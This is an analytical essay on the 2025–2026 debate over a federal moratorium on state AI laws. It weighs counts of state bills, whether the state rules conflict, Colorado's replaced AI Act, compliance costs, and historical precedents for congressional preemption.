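Two days before the House committee published its draft, *1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) reported that state legislators had introduced 1,000 AI bills in just over four months, or almost eight a day. Some supporters of the moratorium then spoke as if there were 1,000 laws, but states had adopted or enacted just over 75 measures by June, according to Chelsea Canada of the National Conference of State Legislatures (Field, 2025, *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban*).

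That number grew because California and some other states finish their legislative work later in the year. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, had counted 136 new laws by November 21 (*2025 Enacted AI Laws*, 2025). Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives a final count of 144 laws out of 1,208 bills, up from 99 laws in 2024. A Stanford report cited in Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) put the 2025 total at 150.

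Timing doesn't explain all the differences. The Transparency Coalition counted 73 AI laws for 2025, while a Vanderbilt University database already had 219 by August. The totals also depend on whether researchers include budget items that mention AI, new study committees, and old criminal statutes that now cover deepfakes, and the Vanderbilt researchers included nearly everything.

Counts of laws that regulate private companies are much lower. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* identified 210 bills in 2025 that could affect how companies develop or use AI, and about 20 of them passed. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) cites a narrower IAPP tracker, limited to bills that apply to private organizations generally. By July, the tracker listed 56 bills, six of which had passed. The most common subject of the year's bills was government's own use of AI, according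 to the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*.

Winters and Weiland work for a consumer group that opposed the moratorium, so they had a reason to prefer small numbers. But Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who favors broad preemption, also thought that most of the 2025 bills were harmless. Winters and Weiland are less convincing when they point out that states Trump won in 2024 passed 62 percent of the laws in the Vanderbilt database. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames Democratic states for the number of laws, but it doesn't show which states' laws cost companies the most. One California law on frontier models could matter more to OpenAI than a dozen Montana laws on deepfakes.

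By June 2026, state legislators were considering more than 1,500 AI bills, according to Goodwin. Tech Policy Press (2026) reported 109 new AI laws and 28 data center laws by July 1, slightly behind the previous year's pace. The content of the bills may have changed more than the pace. In Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), Ball wrote that there were now too many serious bills for one person to follow, and that states were taking several different approaches to each topic. He thought a true patchwork was "perhaps even likely".

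He was writing in mid-January, when hardly any of those bills had passed, and some of his most alarming examples were unlikely to pass, including a Tennessee bill that would have made it a felony to train an AI model to act as a companion. Another Tennessee chatbot bill became law that session, but it only commissioned a study, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Engine, which represents startups and also signed the RAISE letter, has better evidence of a patchwork in the chatbot laws that passed. Washington's covers companion chatbots, for example, while Georgia's also covers chatbots built into other products.

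### Do the laws conflict?

While the moratorium was before Congress, contributors to the newsletter AI Frontiers knew of no clear case in which a company couldn't obey one state AI law without breaking another. But they accepted that the duties under these laws add up, and that the total can be inefficient and costly.

An employer with offices in Texas, Illinois and Connecticut faces different AI rules in each state. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025) lists the Texas and Illinois laws as taking effect in January 2026. The Texas law mostly confirms that existing discrimination law applies to AI and forbids using AI to intentionally violate constitutional rights. Illinois requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and bars uses that have a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*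 (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 1, Connecticut has required employers to say in their official layoff notices whether AI was involved. The employer has more to do than it would in Texas alone, but nothing Illinois or Connecticut requires is illegal in Texas.

A harder test starts on January 1, 2027, when California's rules on automated decisions and Colorado's new law both take effect. A lender operating in both states will have to work through the differences that Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out, the main ones being these:

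| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses above a threshold for revenue, data volume or data sales | Organizations of any size, including nonprofits |
| Which tools count | Those that decide without meaningful human involvement | Those that materially influence a decision, even if a person makes it |
| Before the decision | A detailed notice, including how to opt out | A short notice that the organization uses the tool |
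| Explanation | On request, how the tool used the person's data and what it produced | After an unfavorable decision, what role the tool played |
| Further rights | An opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions | Correction of inaccurate data, and human review |

Suppose a loan officer reads a computer-generated score, checks the rest of the file and then decides. California's rules probably don't apply, because a person with authority made a real decision. Colorado's may well apply if the score affected the outcome. The lender can still comply with both laws by sorting its tools under each state's definition, or by giving all its customers the more generous treatment, though that could mean two sets of notices and a lot of legal work.

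The RAISE letter's phrase "de facto national regulator" describes a different problem, in which one state's rules in effect govern the whole country. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made the same complaint in its June 2025 letter, arguing that because companies want to sell one national product, a strict state's rules limit what people can buy in states that chose not to regulate. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) welcomed much the same process, saying that state laws were increasingly becoming national standards in practice.

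If companies do follow the strictest state's law everywhere, the result is closer to one national rule than to a patchwork. Critics could then reasonably object that legislators in California or New York wrote the rule and voters elsewhere had no say. That objection is stronger than the claim that the laws contradict each other, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaint about 50 different rulebooks, which appears in the same sentence of the RAISE letter.

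New York has since enacted the RAISE Act, which the governor and legislators have agreed to amend (*US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026*, 2026). *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes the New York bill as one of three state proposals with largely similar transparency and whistleblower rules for major AI developers, though New York's also barred releases that posed "unreasonable" risks. This is roughly the copying that Kovacevich had said made compliance easier. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) also found an emerging consensus among state AI laws more broadly, based on those passed from 2023 to 2025. Its review ended before the 2026 chatbot laws, which seem to differ more.

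Chamber of Progress' most detailed complaint about inconsistent rules concerns a single state. In the group's *Oppose HB 1250* (2026), Brianna January told Maryland legislators that a chatbot bill defined consent, profiling and data sales differently from the state's five-month-old privacy law. She said companies would need "a separate compliance track for a single product category". The duplication sounds real, but Maryland's legislature could fix it without Congress by using the privacy law's definitions.

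### Colorado's law

Advocates of preemption relied heavily on Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which Fu and Phillips-Robins called the only comprehensive state law with significant duties for AI developers. The act never took effect. Legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes as narrower.

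The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. Mills reported in October that enforcement was suspended because of the suit, but the attorney general's office has kept writing detailed rules and held a hearing on them on October 26. The U.S. Chamber's submission for that hearing, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), argued that the draft went beyond the statute. For example, the draft would require companies to name every source of the personal data they used, including their suppliers' sources.

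Colorado's experience supports both sides. The state passed a law so broad that its own governor had doubts about it, and companies spent two years preparing for duties that never took effect. But Congress didn't need to override Colorado or Texas, because Colorado's legislators narrowed their law before it applied to anyone and Texas cut back a similar bill before passing it.

### What compliance costs

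The U.S. Chamber's June 2025 letter cited a survey of small businesses in which a quarter said they avoided AI because of legal worries, and most feared that other states' laws would affect them. Richards (2025), who works for the U.S. Chamber, reports that owners also expected compliance and litigation to cost more. The survey measured fears and expectations, not money spent. Owners' legal worries could also be about copyright or customer privacy, which the moratorium would have done little to settle.

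The U.S. Chamber also modeled the cost of applying comprehensive AI rules nationwide, using Colorado's original act as the template. Crenshaw presented this under the heading of the patchwork's economic toll, but it estimates the cost of strict rules, since there would be no patchwork if every state had Colorado's law. A strict federal law would cost companies much the same.

S&P Global (2025) reported a larger estimate from the trade group CCIA, that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. CCIA attributed the savings to cheaper procurement and to tax revenue from an AI productivity boom. The estimate covers the federal budget, not startups' legal costs, and it depends on how much of that boom state laws would have prevented.

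State officials haven't done much better. Crenshaw complained that Colorado's attorney general hadn't published a quantitative estimate of what the new rules would cost businesses. That criticism is fair, since the office is about to enforce them.

Without good figures, people argue from experience. Jutta Williams, who has handled compliance at Google and Meta, told Field that fragmented regulation brings "a lot of cost, a lot of internal friction". Emily Peterson-Cassin of Demand Progress told TechCrunch that companies "comply with different state regulations all the time". Both may be right, since Peterson-Cassin was talking about the most powerful companies in the world. Keir Lamont of the Future of Privacy Forum told Axios that most companies had managed to build one compliance program to cover the differences among state privacy laws, which were more alike than many had expected.

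Small firms plausibly suffer more, because a legal review costs about the same for ten customers as for ten million. Even the AI Frontiers contributors, who opposed the moratorium, accepted this. But legislators can exempt small firms. California's decision rules exempt businesses with less than about $28 million in revenue unless they handle or sell a lot of personal data, while Colorado has no such exemption. The concern about upstarts in the RAISE letter is weaker, because the New York bill targeted major developers.

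### From uniform rules to a moratorium

Someone could accept the complaints about differing state laws and still reject the moratorium because it set no national rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made this objection in the *New York Times* on June 5, 2025. He sympathized with the moratorium's aims but thought AI was moving too fast for a ten-year freeze. Without a federal plan, he wrote, the country would have "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". He wanted Congress to require leading AI companies to publish how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about the results.

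Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, welcomed the article but doubted that Congress would pass any such standard. She also objected to AI companies setting the agenda for their own regulation. Amodei has an interest here, since a company that already publishes its safety tests loses little when its competitors have to do the same. That is a reason to check the details of his proposal, but it doesn't weaken his point about the gap.

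A federal floor would give people in states with no AI laws some protection, and California could still respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress. But companies would still face stricter rules in some states, so anyone whose main complaint is the patchwork has little reason to want a floor alone. Adding a ban on stricter state rules would give companies a single set of rules, but then states couldn't go further if the federal standard was weak or outdated.

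Supporters of a pause replied that Congress needed time. The center-left Progressive Policy Institute made the most careful version of this argument in *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium* (2025). The institute considered ten years too long and objected to using a budget bill, but favored a three-year pause, passed through the ordinary legislative process, while Congress wrote a comprehensive law.

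A pause on state AI laws also removes much of the pressure on Congress to write a federal one. If states can't enforce their AI laws for ten years, a company that dislikes regulation has good reason to let federal talks drag on. A three-year pause is better, because companies would soon face state laws again if Congress did nothing. But state pressure doesn't guarantee a federal law. By 2025, states had been passing comprehensive privacy laws for years, and Congress still hadn't passed its own.

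### How Congress handled earlier technologies

Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviewed how Congress had dealt with earlier technologies and found that it usually overrode state laws only when it replaced them with federal rules. For example, California set the first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s, and carmakers insisted that the state was a special case. They called for national standards only after New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own rules. Congress authorized federal limits in 1965 and overrode state limits in 1967, but let California seek permission to keep stricter rules. Carmakers found two standards manageable.

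Something similar happened with food labels. When many states considered labeling bills in the late 1980s, manufacturers asked Congress to override them. State officials feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement, so Congress wrote tough rules and let states enforce them but not change them. In both cases the prospect of more state laws made industry willing to accept federal regulation, and the moratorium would have removed that prospect for a decade.

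The best precedent for the moratorium's supporters is probably the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which reduced federal regulation and barred states from regulating fares, routes and services. But Congress had already spent decades regulating airlines, and the Federal Aviation Administration continued to regulate safety after the law passed. AI had no equivalent agency in 2025.

Vermont's law on genetically modified food shows how quickly Congress can override a single state. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on such food. Experts broadly agreed at the time that the food posed no extra risk, and about half the states had similar proposals pending. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that overrode it. So Congress can wait to see whether a state AI law causes serious trouble before overriding it, at least when the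 industry is united and the experts agree. Experts are much more divided about the dangers of AI than they were about genetically modified food.

National rules can also disappoint the companies that ask for them. Critics say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration, which both set uniform national rules, have slowed innovation more than safety requires. When rules vary by state, a company that objects to Colorado's can still launch its product in Texas first.

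Fu and Phillips-Robins thought the case for federal rules was strongest for the development of AI models, because companies build a model once at great expense and sell it everywhere, and federal agencies know more than states do about dangers such as biological weapons. They thought the case for overriding states was weaker in housing and insurance, where state regulators have long experience with local markets. The RAISE letter's claims about conflicts were loose, but on this view it concerned the kind of law that Congress has the best reason to replace. The House moratorium would have gone well beyond that kind of law, to state rules on hiring, lending and housing.
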